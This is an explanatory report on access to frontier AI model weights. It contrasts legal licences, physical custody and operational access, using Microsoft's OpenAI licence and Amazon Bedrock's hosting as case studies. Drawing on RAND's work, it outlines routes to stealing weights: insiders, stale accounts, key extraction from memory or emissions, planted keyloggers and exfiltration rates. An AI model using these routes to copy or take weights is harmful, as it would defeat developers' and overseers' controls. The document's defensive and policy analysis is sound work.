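# Legal Rights, Physical Custody and Operational Access to Frontier AI Model Weights

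## What it takes to run a model, and three kinds of exposure

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that it learns in training. A developer, meaning the company that trains a model and decides who else may have it, needs a great deal of computing to produce them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once training ends, the weights are ordinary computer files. With the right code and hardware, they are enough to run the model, and copying them costs almost nothing.

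A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at a given date. The developers of such models no longer hold the weights alone. Some investors have licences to them, cloud companies and data-centre owners have them on their premises, and some partners run them on their own machines. People call each of these "access to the weights", although an organization can have one without the others.

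### Files, code and accelerators

Most developers of private models do not publish how large the models are, so the clearest figures come from a company that lets anyone download its weights. Moonshot AI's Chinese model *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to its model card. At 16 bits each, a common precision, these would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained the model to work with numbers of about four bits, and the published version is 1.56 terabytes in 96 files. The company also released the weights of a successor for download in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

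A user who posted a test on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their models, ran Kimi K3 on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. These chips are built for the arithmetic of neural networks and have 141 gigabytes of memory each. No single chip could hold the model, so the serving software spread it over all sixteen, with about 103 gigabytes on each. Loading the weights took a little over eleven minutes, and the whole startup took thirteen. An earlier attempt with a different serving program had failed, even though the user had every file and enough chips. That program put about 130 gigabytes on each chip, apparently because of a fault in its loading code, and left too little memory for the model to work in.

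Running a private model takes every weight file, the model code and enough accelerators, plus the decryption key, because its developer encrypts the files. Usable weights are a complete set that the holder can decrypt and run, given the model code and enough hardware.

The four requirements are not equally good barriers. RAND judged a model's architecture, the design that the code implements, harder to keep secret than the weights. An engineer can remember it, many staff need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights. Accelerators can be rented, and RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The files and the key are therefore the stronger barriers, but a thief may not need all the files. Many large models consist of separate "experts", only a few of which process any one token (16 of 896 in Kimi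 K3), and RAND warned that a quarter of such a model might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities.

### The path of a copy

A developer can keep a private model's weights encrypted while sending a copy to a partner. The developer encrypts the files on its own storage servers and keeps the key in a separate key management system, which releases keys only to approved accounts and machines. RAND placed 256-bit encryption and this kind of key store at the second of its five security levels, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers. The files stay encrypted as they cross the network, so someone who taps the line records only unreadable data. They can then sit encrypted on disks in the partner's building for months. While the files are stored this way, a thief who takes only the disks cannot run the model.

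When somebody starts the model, the partner's server requests the decryption key from the key management system, which checks the request and releases the key. The server decrypts the files as it reads them and sends the weights to the accelerators, each of which keeps its share in memory. Ordinary accelerators can only calculate with unencrypted weights, so the weights stay readable in memory for as long as the model runs, which for a commercial service is day and night. The exception is when the partner uses confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory during use so that the machine's operator should be unable to read it.

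The process can also leave copies behind. A server may keep decrypted files in its main memory or on a local disk to speed up the next start, and administrators make backups. RAND treats such extra copies, including forgotten ones left over from training, as a separate attack route. A developer will find them hard to track on its own network and harder to track on someone else's.

What the partner can do with the copy depends on who may obtain the decryption key and who administers the server that holds the decrypted weights. A partner that can obtain the key and administers the server can run the model whenever it likes. If the developer has kept both powers to itself, the partner has only encrypted disks and servers it cannot log in to, so it cannot run the model itself.

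### Running, querying and reading

Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. They send text to a service, which runs the model on machines that the developer or its host administers and returns the output. (A host is an organization whose data centre or servers run a model for someone else.) Moonshot AI lets customers either pay to query Kimi K3 on its servers or download the weights and run the model themselves. A developer can log the queries sent to its service, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can do none of this to holders of usable weights, who can also remove the safety filters or train the model further.

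RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, by querying them through the ordinary paid interface. A rival can also train an imitation on a model's answers, but the imitation is a different model. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model by querying it, with some thinking it very easy and others obviously infeasible. A paying customer's contract covers the answers and gives no claim on the weights.

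Inside an organization that runs a model, permission to read the weights is separate from the ability to read them. Permission comes from a contract or staff policy, while ability depends on how the machines are set up. RAND recommends that, at its third security level, even authorized staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher could then send data through the model and get results back without reading the weights. Such software is easy to get wrong. If a function returns one weight at a time, a patient user could call it until they had the full set, and many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give full access to the weights. Conversely, an administrator with no permission to look at the model may have an account that can read the memory of the machine it runs on, and a thief who steals that account gets the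 same access.

### Legal right, physical custody, operational access

These distinctions give three kinds of exposure. A legal right is a licence or other entitlement to use, copy, host or modify a model, whether or not a copy has been delivered. Some rights are contingent, meaning they begin, end or change when a stated event occurs. An organization has physical custody if the storage or servers containing the weights, encrypted or not, are on premises it controls. It has operational access if its staff or systems can have the weights decrypted and run on machines it administers; sending queries to someone else's service does not count.

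Frontier models need data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators. Building these is so expensive that developers often rent the capacity instead (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*), which leaves someone else with custody of the weights.

Each kind can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The table illustrates them with an invented developer, an investor in it, a cloud company and the landlord of a data-centre building. Each row describes a separate situation.

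| Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer runs its model on its own servers in its own building. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The cloud company hosts the model under contract in its own data centre, but the developer administers the servers and controls the key. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The developer runs its model on servers that it rents in the cloud company's data centre. |
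| Yes | No | No | The investor has a licence to the model and has never received a copy. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The cloud company's licence has ended, but the files are still in its data centre and its key still works. |
| No | Yes | No | The landlord's building contains the developer's locked servers. |
| No | No | Yes | The investor's engineers still have administrator accounts from a trial whose agreement has lapsed, on servers in the cloud company's data centre. |
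| No | No | No | The investor owns shares in the developer and has no licence to its models. |

The two rows that pair operational access with no legal right can arise without a break-in, if an agreement expires and nobody closes the account. The second row is the hardest to verify from outside. It holds only if the cloud company's own technicians cannot get into the servers, and whether to treat a host's staff as insiders is disputed. Public evidence is better for legal rights and physical custody than for operational access. Companies announce licences and publish parts of their contracts, and data centres are large buildings with known owners, but outsiders seldom see which accounts can obtain a decryption key.

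### What each kind adds to the risk

RAND's 2024 report still has the standard list of ways to steal weights. RAND staff and a co-author from the security firm Pattern Labs interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and identified 38 attack methods in nine categories, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They found real cases of the vast majority of these methods, mostly at banks, government agencies and ordinary technology firms. The report counted one known leak of frontier weights, arguably two, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral. The list is good evidence that the methods work, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone has tried them on an AI developer.

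A licence creates a risk of theft only when the holder asks for delivery and the developer has to send a copy to a place it does not control. RAND described a hostile version of this route, which it called organizational leverage. An investor, for instance, promotes a collaboration with another institution, which then receives legitimate access. RAND's fourth security level therefore includes vetting investors, but the extra copy needs the same protection whatever the motive of the person who asked for it. RAND's third level also requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy, and a licence signed years earlier can turn that approval into a formality.

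Whoever has custody of the hardware is exposed to physical attack. Robbers at a Chicago data centre incapacitated the guard and took server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. Stolen encrypted disks are useless without the key, so tampering is the greater worry. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at a London bank and installed devices to record what staff typed. An intruder can install similar devices in a server room and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. Attackers can also freeze a computer's memory chips and read the keys left in them, or infer keys from a machine's power use or electrical emissions. Many experts think this last method is far too slow to extract terabytes of weights, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long.

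Operational access puts readable weights within reach of the partner's staff and any intruder who takes over their accounts. Staff can misuse a model without copying it by running it where the developer cannot watch. The risk of copying depends on how fast data can leave. RAND suggested limiting a server to sending out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour as one safeguard. At that rate, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take more than four centuries to copy, whereas an ordinary ten-gigabit network connection would transfer them in about 21 minutes. A developer can impose such a limit on its own machines, but has to rely on the partner to enforce it on the partner's machines.

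RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but disagreed on how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some thought security impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The third-level benchmark allows at most 100 people limited access, 50 direct access on an isolated network, and 20 the ability to make copies. It allows third-party services no access to the weights. Read strictly, the rule on third-party services forbids much of what developers now arrange with their partners. But the same report lists on-premises deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently, among the settings that need protection, so RAND evidently expected such arrangements.

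Later work has added to the list but has not closed the main gap. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's method to the techniques behind the models and counted 44 ways to steal those techniques. It notes that access to weights can also reveal some of them, so a partner who can read the weights may learn something about how the developer built the model. Meanwhile, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

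The 2024 report recommended two hardware protections for weights in use: confidential computing, and a tamper-proof module that would run a model without ever releasing its weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders from industry, government and research what the field most needed to do, and these two ranked fourth and eighth in importance. Two of the 2024 report's authors also worked on this study, and some of its other authors sell security services to AI companies, so it is not an independent check on RAND's view. It does show that experts in 2026 still saw both as work to be done.

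## Microsoft and OpenAI: a licence that covers the weights

Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI and received, among other things, a licence to its technology. Outsiders know a good deal about the licence because the two companies have published summaries of its terms and a court case revealed more. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued OpenAI, two of its leaders and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission to enrich insiders and Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 about the deals of 2019, 2021 and 2023. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported that Microsoft supplied money, cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers in exchange for a financial return, OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence to use the technology and sell products based on it. OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products.

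Nadella told the court that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and that he wanted to be sure it could use the resulting intellectual property (IP), according to GeekWire. Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft Role* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's IP but no control over the company. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit arm, but shares alone would give it no claim on any weights.

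### The terms of October 2025

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) published a short list of the changes. Microsoft (2025) also posted the announcement and furnished a copy to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That gives it more weight than an ordinary press release, because securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors, but it only summarizes the agreement. The companies' 2019 contract, which became a trial exhibit, ran to 36 pages, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of an item in The Verge.

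Under the October terms, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The rights cover models that OpenAI builds after it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not publish what the guardrails are or who decides whether they are appropriate.

Microsoft's rights to research IP end sooner. OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft keeps its rights to these through 2030 or until a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI's example of research IP was "models intended for internal deployment or research only". "Beyond that," it wrote, "research IP does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code", fine-tuning code (used to train a finished model further) or data-centre technology,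 and Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

Microsoft's right to the weights, architecture and inference code (the program that runs the model) of any model that OpenAI sells fairly clearly continues after a panel verifies AGI, because these are not research IP. OpenAI gave no separate end date for these rights. They probably last until 2032, as the model licence does, because that licence would be of little use without the weights and the code. Microsoft also has its own accelerators, but neither company has published anything about the decryption key.

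Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI keeps for its own use are less clear, because the phrase "Beyond that" has two possible meanings. It may mean "apart from the internal models just mentioned". An internal model, including its weights, would then be research IP, and Microsoft's right to it would end after 2030 or when a panel verifies AGI. Alternatively, the sentence may exclude all weights from research IP, so that only the methods behind an internal model count as research. Microsoft's right to the internal weights would then last through 2032. The wording favours the shorter term, because OpenAI listed the models themselves as research IP, and a model without its weights is only a design. In website notes on the agreement, Lockwood found the split unclear and asked whether Microsoft keeps rights to both kinds of IP on different terms. The two end dates suggest that it does. On either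 reading, Microsoft had some right in October 2025 to models that OpenAI never meant to sell.

The category also depends on OpenAI's intentions, so a model could move from one category to the other without any change to its weights. A model that OpenAI has finished but not yet released presumably counts as a product, while one that it reserves for its own researchers is research IP. Developers also use large internal models to train smaller ones for sale. Microsoft would have a right to the smaller model through 2032, but to the larger one only for as long as the research rights lasted. If a panel had verified AGI under these terms, OpenAI could have kept a later model from Microsoft by using it only in-house.

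Besides running finished models, Microsoft may use OpenAI's IP to develop AGI. If it does so before OpenAI declares AGI, the October terms limit the computing power behind the resulting models, but the limits are significantly higher than the computing power used to train the leading models of the time. In *Where Dependence Sits* (April 2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner wrote that Microsoft could integrate OpenAI models into its own products and resell them through its Azure cloud service. The firm found that Anthropic had granted Amazon no comparable IP rights, although Amazon had also invested heavily in Anthropic.

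### The amendment of April 2026

On April 27, four days after the law firm's comparison, OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies had changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so the amendment mostly gave Microsoft's consent to what OpenAI was already doing.

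| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever progress OpenAI makes, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research IP | Through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned |
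| Limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP to build AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

AGI had been a condition of the partnership from the beginning. The 2019 contract defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes. Nadella testified that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Microsoft's licence could therefore have ended at any time, on an event that was hard to define. The October 2025 agreement fixed the end date for models and products and left AGI to govern the other terms in the table. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (quoted in Willison, 2026).

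Two months later, The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that the April amendment removed the AGI clause entirely. It also reported that the earlier agreement had left Microsoft to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but in the procedure OpenAI had published, OpenAI made the declaration and the panel verified it. Foley likewise concluded that the AGI condition was gone, citing OpenAI's statement that revenue-share payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That phrase applies only to the payments. AGI no longer affects the payments or exclusivity, but the April announcement does not mention research IP, the limits on building AGI, the panel or AGI itself.

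It is therefore unclear whether the research rights survive. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, which suggests that they last through 2030 and preserve a small part of the AGI clause. But the companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and keeping a panel of experts for this one purpose would be an odd way to do that. Two days later, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had a frontier model "royalty free, with all the IP rights" until 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). He was speaking loosely on an earnings call, and "all" may mean all the rights to models and products. If the research rights lapsed, Microsoft may have lost its claim to OpenAI's internal models, or the companies may have added those models to the main licence. Survival is the most likely outcome, but only by a small margin.

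### What a licence does in law

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, and it does not transfer ownership. The main form of property in weights is the trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Whether copyright also covers weights is unsettled, since a training process produces them and no person writes them.

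In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue a thief in federal court. The Act defines an owner as anyone with rightful title to the secret or a licence in it, so Microsoft could sue in its own name over stolen OpenAI weights, whether the thief took them from Microsoft or from OpenAI. Microsoft should still have this right after the April 2026 amendment, because the definition does not distinguish between exclusive and non-exclusive licences. Copyright law, by contrast, lets a licensee sue only if its licence is exclusive. Under the Act, a judge can also, in extraordinary cases, order the seizure of stolen material before the accused person knows about the case, which could matter for files that take only minutes to copy.

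Although Microsoft is an owner under the Act, it is still bound by its licence. If it used the weights in ways OpenAI had not permitted, OpenAI could sue it for breach of contract and possibly for misappropriating the trade secret. Each additional holder also adds to the developer's legal risk. A court could deny trade-secret protection if the developer had let careless partners hold the weights, and the protection is lost once the weights are public.

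Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code protects licensees when a licensor goes bankrupt. A bankrupt company can "reject" a continuing contract, which means it stops performing and leaves the other side to claim damages. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt licensor use this power to take back a licensee's rights to a metal-coating process. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n), which lets a licensee of intellectual property, including trade secrets, choose to keep its rights for the rest of the contract's term. The licensee must keep paying royalties. It can enforce an exclusivity clause but cannot make the bankrupt company do further work.

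The licensee keeps its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy began. If OpenAI went bankrupt in 2029, Microsoft could keep using the models that existed by then through 2032, but it could not require anyone to train or repair a model. The royalties it owed would probably be small or nil. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in April 2026 to think of the IP as royalty-free, because the amendment had ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. The Code also requires the bankrupt company to hand over the licensed property on request, but only to the extent the contract already provides for this. A licensee that never negotiated delivery could therefore keep its right to a model but have no way to get the files.

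### How a licence becomes a copy

Licensees ordinarily secure a copy through a delivery clause. For weights, the clause would need to specify which versions the developer sends, how soon after training, in what format and to which machines, and who holds the decryption key. Without one, a licensee with a right to "models" can ask for a copy, but the developer can argue that letting the licensee query its servers satisfies the contract.

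Hosting is a shorter route and best fits Microsoft. OpenAI trained its models on supercomputers Microsoft built, so the first copy of the weights was inside a Microsoft building when training ended. The licence could then take effect if OpenAI gave Microsoft's accounts access to the key or placed a second copy on servers Microsoft administers. Now that OpenAI uses several clouds, some models may start elsewhere. But under the April 2026 terms that OpenAI published, its products still go on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft lacks something a product needs and decides not to add it. For any product that follows this rule, OpenAI must have a copy of the weights on Azure by the day of release.

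Companies that fear a supplier's collapse often use escrow, in which an independent agent keeps a copy and releases it if a stated event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Section 365(n) protects these arrangements by barring the bankrupt company from interfering with a licensee's contractual right to collect the copy from someone else. Software companies have long put source code in escrow, but weights are more awkward because the agent would need every new version, the matching code and the key, and would then hold usable weights. Giving the key to one agent and the files to another would reduce that risk. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement contains anything about escrow or delivery, and Microsoft has little need of escrow for models that already run in its data centres.

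The announcements also leave out what Microsoft must delete when its rights end. If the research rights survived the April amendment and a panel verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft's right to OpenAI's internal models would end that day, but any copies on its servers would remain until someone deleted them.

### What Microsoft has done with the models

The clearest evidence that OpenAI gave Microsoft a copy of a model is a text message. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model, and Musk complained in public that this was the opposite of open. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to him the next month: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". The message became Exhibit 105 in the trial, and techyes' *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial* (2026) reproduces The Verge's list of the exhibits.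 Altman contrasted the copy with the paid interface through which OpenAI would keep offering the model to everyone, so he probably meant more than access to a service. The admission is more credible because he was trying to reassure Musk and had reason to play down what Microsoft had received. The message proves only that OpenAI delivered one model, six years ago.

Microsoft had access to at least one OpenAI model, GPT-4, before its release. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023 and described the model behind it only as a new one from OpenAI, more powerful than ChatGPT. On March 14, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft disclosed that Bing had been using a version of it customized for search. Bing's early use of GPT-4 is weaker evidence about who administered the servers, because OpenAI could in principle have run the model on Microsoft's behalf.

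Press reports suggest that the companies disagreed in 2024 about what Microsoft should receive along with the models. The New York Times reported in October of that year that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed procedure. According to a March 2025 report in The Information, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI division, had complained on a video call the previous autumn that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it trained its o1 model to work through problems at length before answering. Both reports relied on unnamed people, and neither established that anyone had withheld or copied weights. The o1 dispute fits a distinction that the companies wrote into their agreement a year later. A partner can run a model from its weights and code without learning the training method, which OpenAI came to define as research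 IP. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* described Microsoft's "under-the-hood access" to the models as a reported sticking point in the 2025 talks.

Microsoft can also learn about the models by placing staff inside OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Nadella testified about a right to embed 20 full-time Microsoft employees there, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees. Embedded staff could learn a great deal about methods without access to the weights. If they work only on OpenAI's systems, their presence does not count as operational access.

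The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from Microsoft's earnings calls. In April Nadella said that Microsoft was "innovating on OpenAI IP", citing changes to how its Copilot assistant searches for information in several steps and how much reasoning it does for a given request. Engineers could make some changes of this kind with software around a model, so they do not prove that anyone altered the weights. Nadella also said that work on software and hardware had raised the throughput of Microsoft's most-used Copilot models by 40 percent. A company does this kind of work on systems it operates itself, but he did not name the models.

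On its earnings call for the quarter that ended in June 2026, Microsoft added that its own accelerator, the Maia 200, was now supporting OpenAI models. To move a model to a new kind of chip, engineers have to divide the weights among the chips, adapt the inference code to the hardware and check that the answers still match, which they can do only by running the decrypted model. OpenAI's staff may have helped, but Microsoft designed the chip and installed it in its own data centres in Iowa and Arizona, so it is hard to see how OpenAI models could run there without Microsoft's systems having operational access.

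### Grading Microsoft's access

Microsoft has legal rights to, physical custody of and operational access to the weights of the models that OpenAI sells. There is much less evidence of this for models that OpenAI keeps to itself.

| Kind of exposure | Models OpenAI sells | Models OpenAI keeps for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Yes, through 2032. Strong evidence: both companies published the term, and Nadella repeated it to investors. | Yes under the October 2025 terms, until 2030 or verified AGI. Uncertain since April 2026. |
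| Physical custody | Yes. Strong evidence: Azure gets OpenAI's products first, and Microsoft's own chips run OpenAI models. | Likely for any model that OpenAI trains or stores on Azure, but no published list shows which ones. |
| Operational access | Yes. Good evidence, most of it indirect: the Maia 200 statement for 2026 and Altman's message for GPT-3 in 2020. | No direct evidence. |

A contract clause on delivery or key management, or testimony from an engineer who had loaded the weights, would raise the grade for operational access. The trial made many of the companies' documents public, but the best-known ones concern money and control. Nadella's statement that Microsoft had access to a frontier model "with all the IP rights" is strong evidence of what Microsoft is allowed to do, but weaker evidence of what any particular engineer can do, since a company with full rights can still restrict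 the key to a few accounts.

People at Microsoft who can run the weights must also protect them, and the company's own record shows that this is difficult. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, describes an attack that began in late November 2023. A group associated with a foreign state tried common passwords on many accounts, got into an old test account, and from there reached employees' email. The attackers then used information from the messages to enter some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft's account of the attack contains nothing about model weights.

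## Amazon Bedrock and similar services: the cloud company runs the model

Microsoft has a broad licence to OpenAI's technology, but a cloud company with much narrower rights can also run a developer's private model every day, by selling it through a managed model service. In such a service, the cloud company operates the model and customers only query it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, calls its version Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*, it offers Amazon's own models and those of eleven outside developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

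A developer that wants to sell through Bedrock has to hand over a copy of the weights.

### How a model gets onto Bedrock

Amazon divides its cloud into accounts, each with its own storage, servers and permissions. Nobody working in one account can access another unless the other account's owner allows it. Bedrock uses separate accounts to keep the developer, the customer and Amazon's own operating team apart.

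The developer starts by uploading its files. In 2024 a contributor to AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, quoted the Bedrock documentation of the time, under which each developer had an "escrow account" for its models. Bedrock's inference account, which answers queries, had permission to call the models there. The escrow account was a delivery point inside Amazon's cloud, and no independent agent held the files.

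Raj Pathak described the next steps at Amazon's security conference that year. According to a summary of the talk, AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), Bedrock stored the files of each base model (the version the developer delivers) in a separate account on Amazon's S3 storage service. The software that answered queries fetched the model from there. The Bedrock team owned and operated the account where the models ran. A large customer could reserve capacity, but the reserved servers were still in the Bedrock team's account.

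Amazon also gives each developer's models a dedicated deployment account, which the developer cannot enter, according to AWS re:Post's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The developer therefore cannot log in to see which machines hold its model, count the copies or delete one. It has to rely on its contract and on what Amazon reports.

The number of copies of a model can grow quickly, because each Amazon cloud region (a group of data centres) that runs the model needs its own copy. Customers can also pay to fine-tune some models on their own examples, in which case Bedrock trains a separate copy of the base model. The customer can query the fine-tuned model, which stays in the region where it was made, but the new weights remain in Amazon's accounts.

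### Who holds the keys

Poolside, which develops AI models for programming, has written that its models on Bedrock stay encrypted on disk in a deployment account it cannot access, and that running them requires "customer-managed" keys. Amazon uses that term for keys that an AWS customer, rather than Amazon, creates and controls. The customer here could be Poolside or a company that buys its model. The machine that stores the model also cannot open outgoing connections, which would make it harder for an intruder to send the weights elsewhere. Poolside now calls this a legacy arrangement, and larger developers may have negotiated different terms.

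A customer can encrypt its fine-tuned model with its own key, but Bedrock then creates a grant, a standing permission to use that key. The grant covers decryption, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. If the customer withdraws the grant, Bedrock cannot decrypt the files again, but any weights already loaded into memory would stay there until the servers stopped or reloaded.

A developer that kept its own key for a base model would be in much the same position. Bedrock answers queries around the clock and starts new servers when demand rises, so its systems need to be able to use the key without someone at the developer approving each start. Owning the key lets a developer cut off future use, but Amazon's machines can still read the weights until then.

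### Who can enter the accounts and what they can see

AWS has long given staff access only to the systems they need for a task, only for as long as they need it, and logged what they do. In December 2025, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* described a stricter design in which no Amazon employee can sign in to the servers. Mantle is a new inference engine, the software and servers that run Bedrock's models. Engineers left out the usual tools for remote login, so staff manage the system through automation and restricted interfaces. Mantle accepts a software update only if it carries a valid signature. The parts that handle weights also use attestation, in which a security module signs a statement of what software a machine is running. The module is part of Nitro, the custom hardware and software beneath Amazon's rented servers.

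Customers see only the model's answers. On Bedrock, AWS does not pass customers' prompts or the outputs to the model's developer, so the developer has to rely on Amazon to spot misuse and close accounts.

How much customer traffic AWS keeps, and how it reviews that traffic, depends on the model. For OpenAI's private models, an automatic filter flags some traffic, which AWS keeps for up to 30 days and checks with software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees may read what the filter flags. Anthropic requires this human review as a condition of access to the two models. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock rejects requests from customers who have not switched on a setting that permits it.

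In an earlier version of the same page, AWS told customers that by choosing the setting they instructed it to share their data with the developer. Security analysts at Securosis criticized Amazon for explaining how to turn sharing on without giving equal prominence to the control that lets an organization forbid it. AWS now labels the sharing option as legacy and shares no data under it. Developers' access to customers' data is limited partly by technical barriers and partly by Amazon's policy.

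### A narrow right and full use

Amazon has physical custody of the models on Bedrock because they are on its servers. It also has operational access because Bedrock's systems decrypt and run the weights, even if no employee can log in.

To run a developer's model on Bedrock, Amazon needs only the right to copy the files into its accounts, run them, answer customers' queries and, where it sells fine-tuning, make modified copies for the customers who ordered them. It does not need permission to study the weights or build them into its own products. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found that Amazon's rights to Anthropic's models are narrower than Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's. For some models, the developer is the seller and Amazon only runs the model, so customers get a separate AWS Marketplace bill. Amazon's service terms call these models "Third-Party Content".

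A narrow contract does not change what the servers can do, so Bedrock could still run a model after the contract ended, until someone at Amazon withdrew the model.

Claude Platform on AWS is easy to confuse with Bedrock because it also lets customers use Anthropic's models through an Amazon account and pay through Amazon. However, AWS's comparison of the two lists AWS as the operator of Bedrock and Anthropic as the operator of Claude Platform. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* adds that the data leaves the AWS boundary. That boundary depends on who controls the systems, not where they are. Anthropic may well run the service on servers it rents in Amazon's buildings, in which case Amazon would have custody of the weights without operating the model.

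Anthropic itself runs Claude for customers who order it through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of models, and Microsoft also names Anthropic as the operator. Customers choose whether Anthropic runs the service on Azure's machines or on its own infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Azure's machines, so customers who want a Fable or Mythos model get it from Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic does let Amazon run Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, so it has evidently not applied a single rule to all its partners.

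### OpenAI's models on Amazon's and Google's clouds

AWS began selling OpenAI's proprietary models to selected customers on April 28, 2026, according to its announcement *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). The day before, OpenAI and Microsoft had announced that OpenAI could use any cloud. Amazon had already announced a large investment in OpenAI in February, along with a plan to build software for AI agents together, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. On June 1, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on general sale in AWS's ordinary regions and in GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for government work.

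Amazon's documents show that AWS runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock. OpenAI's announcement focused on purchasing and security and did not name the operator. Amazon (2026) stated that both models run on Bedrock's "next-generation inference engine", which is how AWS describes Mantle. In the Mantle post, AWS wrote that models run only in an account that Bedrock owns and developers cannot access. AWS also stores and checks flagged traffic to OpenAI's models without sharing it with OpenAI, which would make little sense if OpenAI ran the servers. Bedrock's agents "powered by OpenAI" use OpenAI's software to plan and carry out tasks, but according to the FAQ, all their model inference runs on Bedrock.

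Amazon therefore has custody of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 and operational access to them. All the evidence comes from Amazon, but business customers rely on its statements when deciding where their data may go, so a false one would hurt Amazon commercially. The evidence does not establish who controls the decryption key, or whether OpenAI can cut off Amazon's access remotely.

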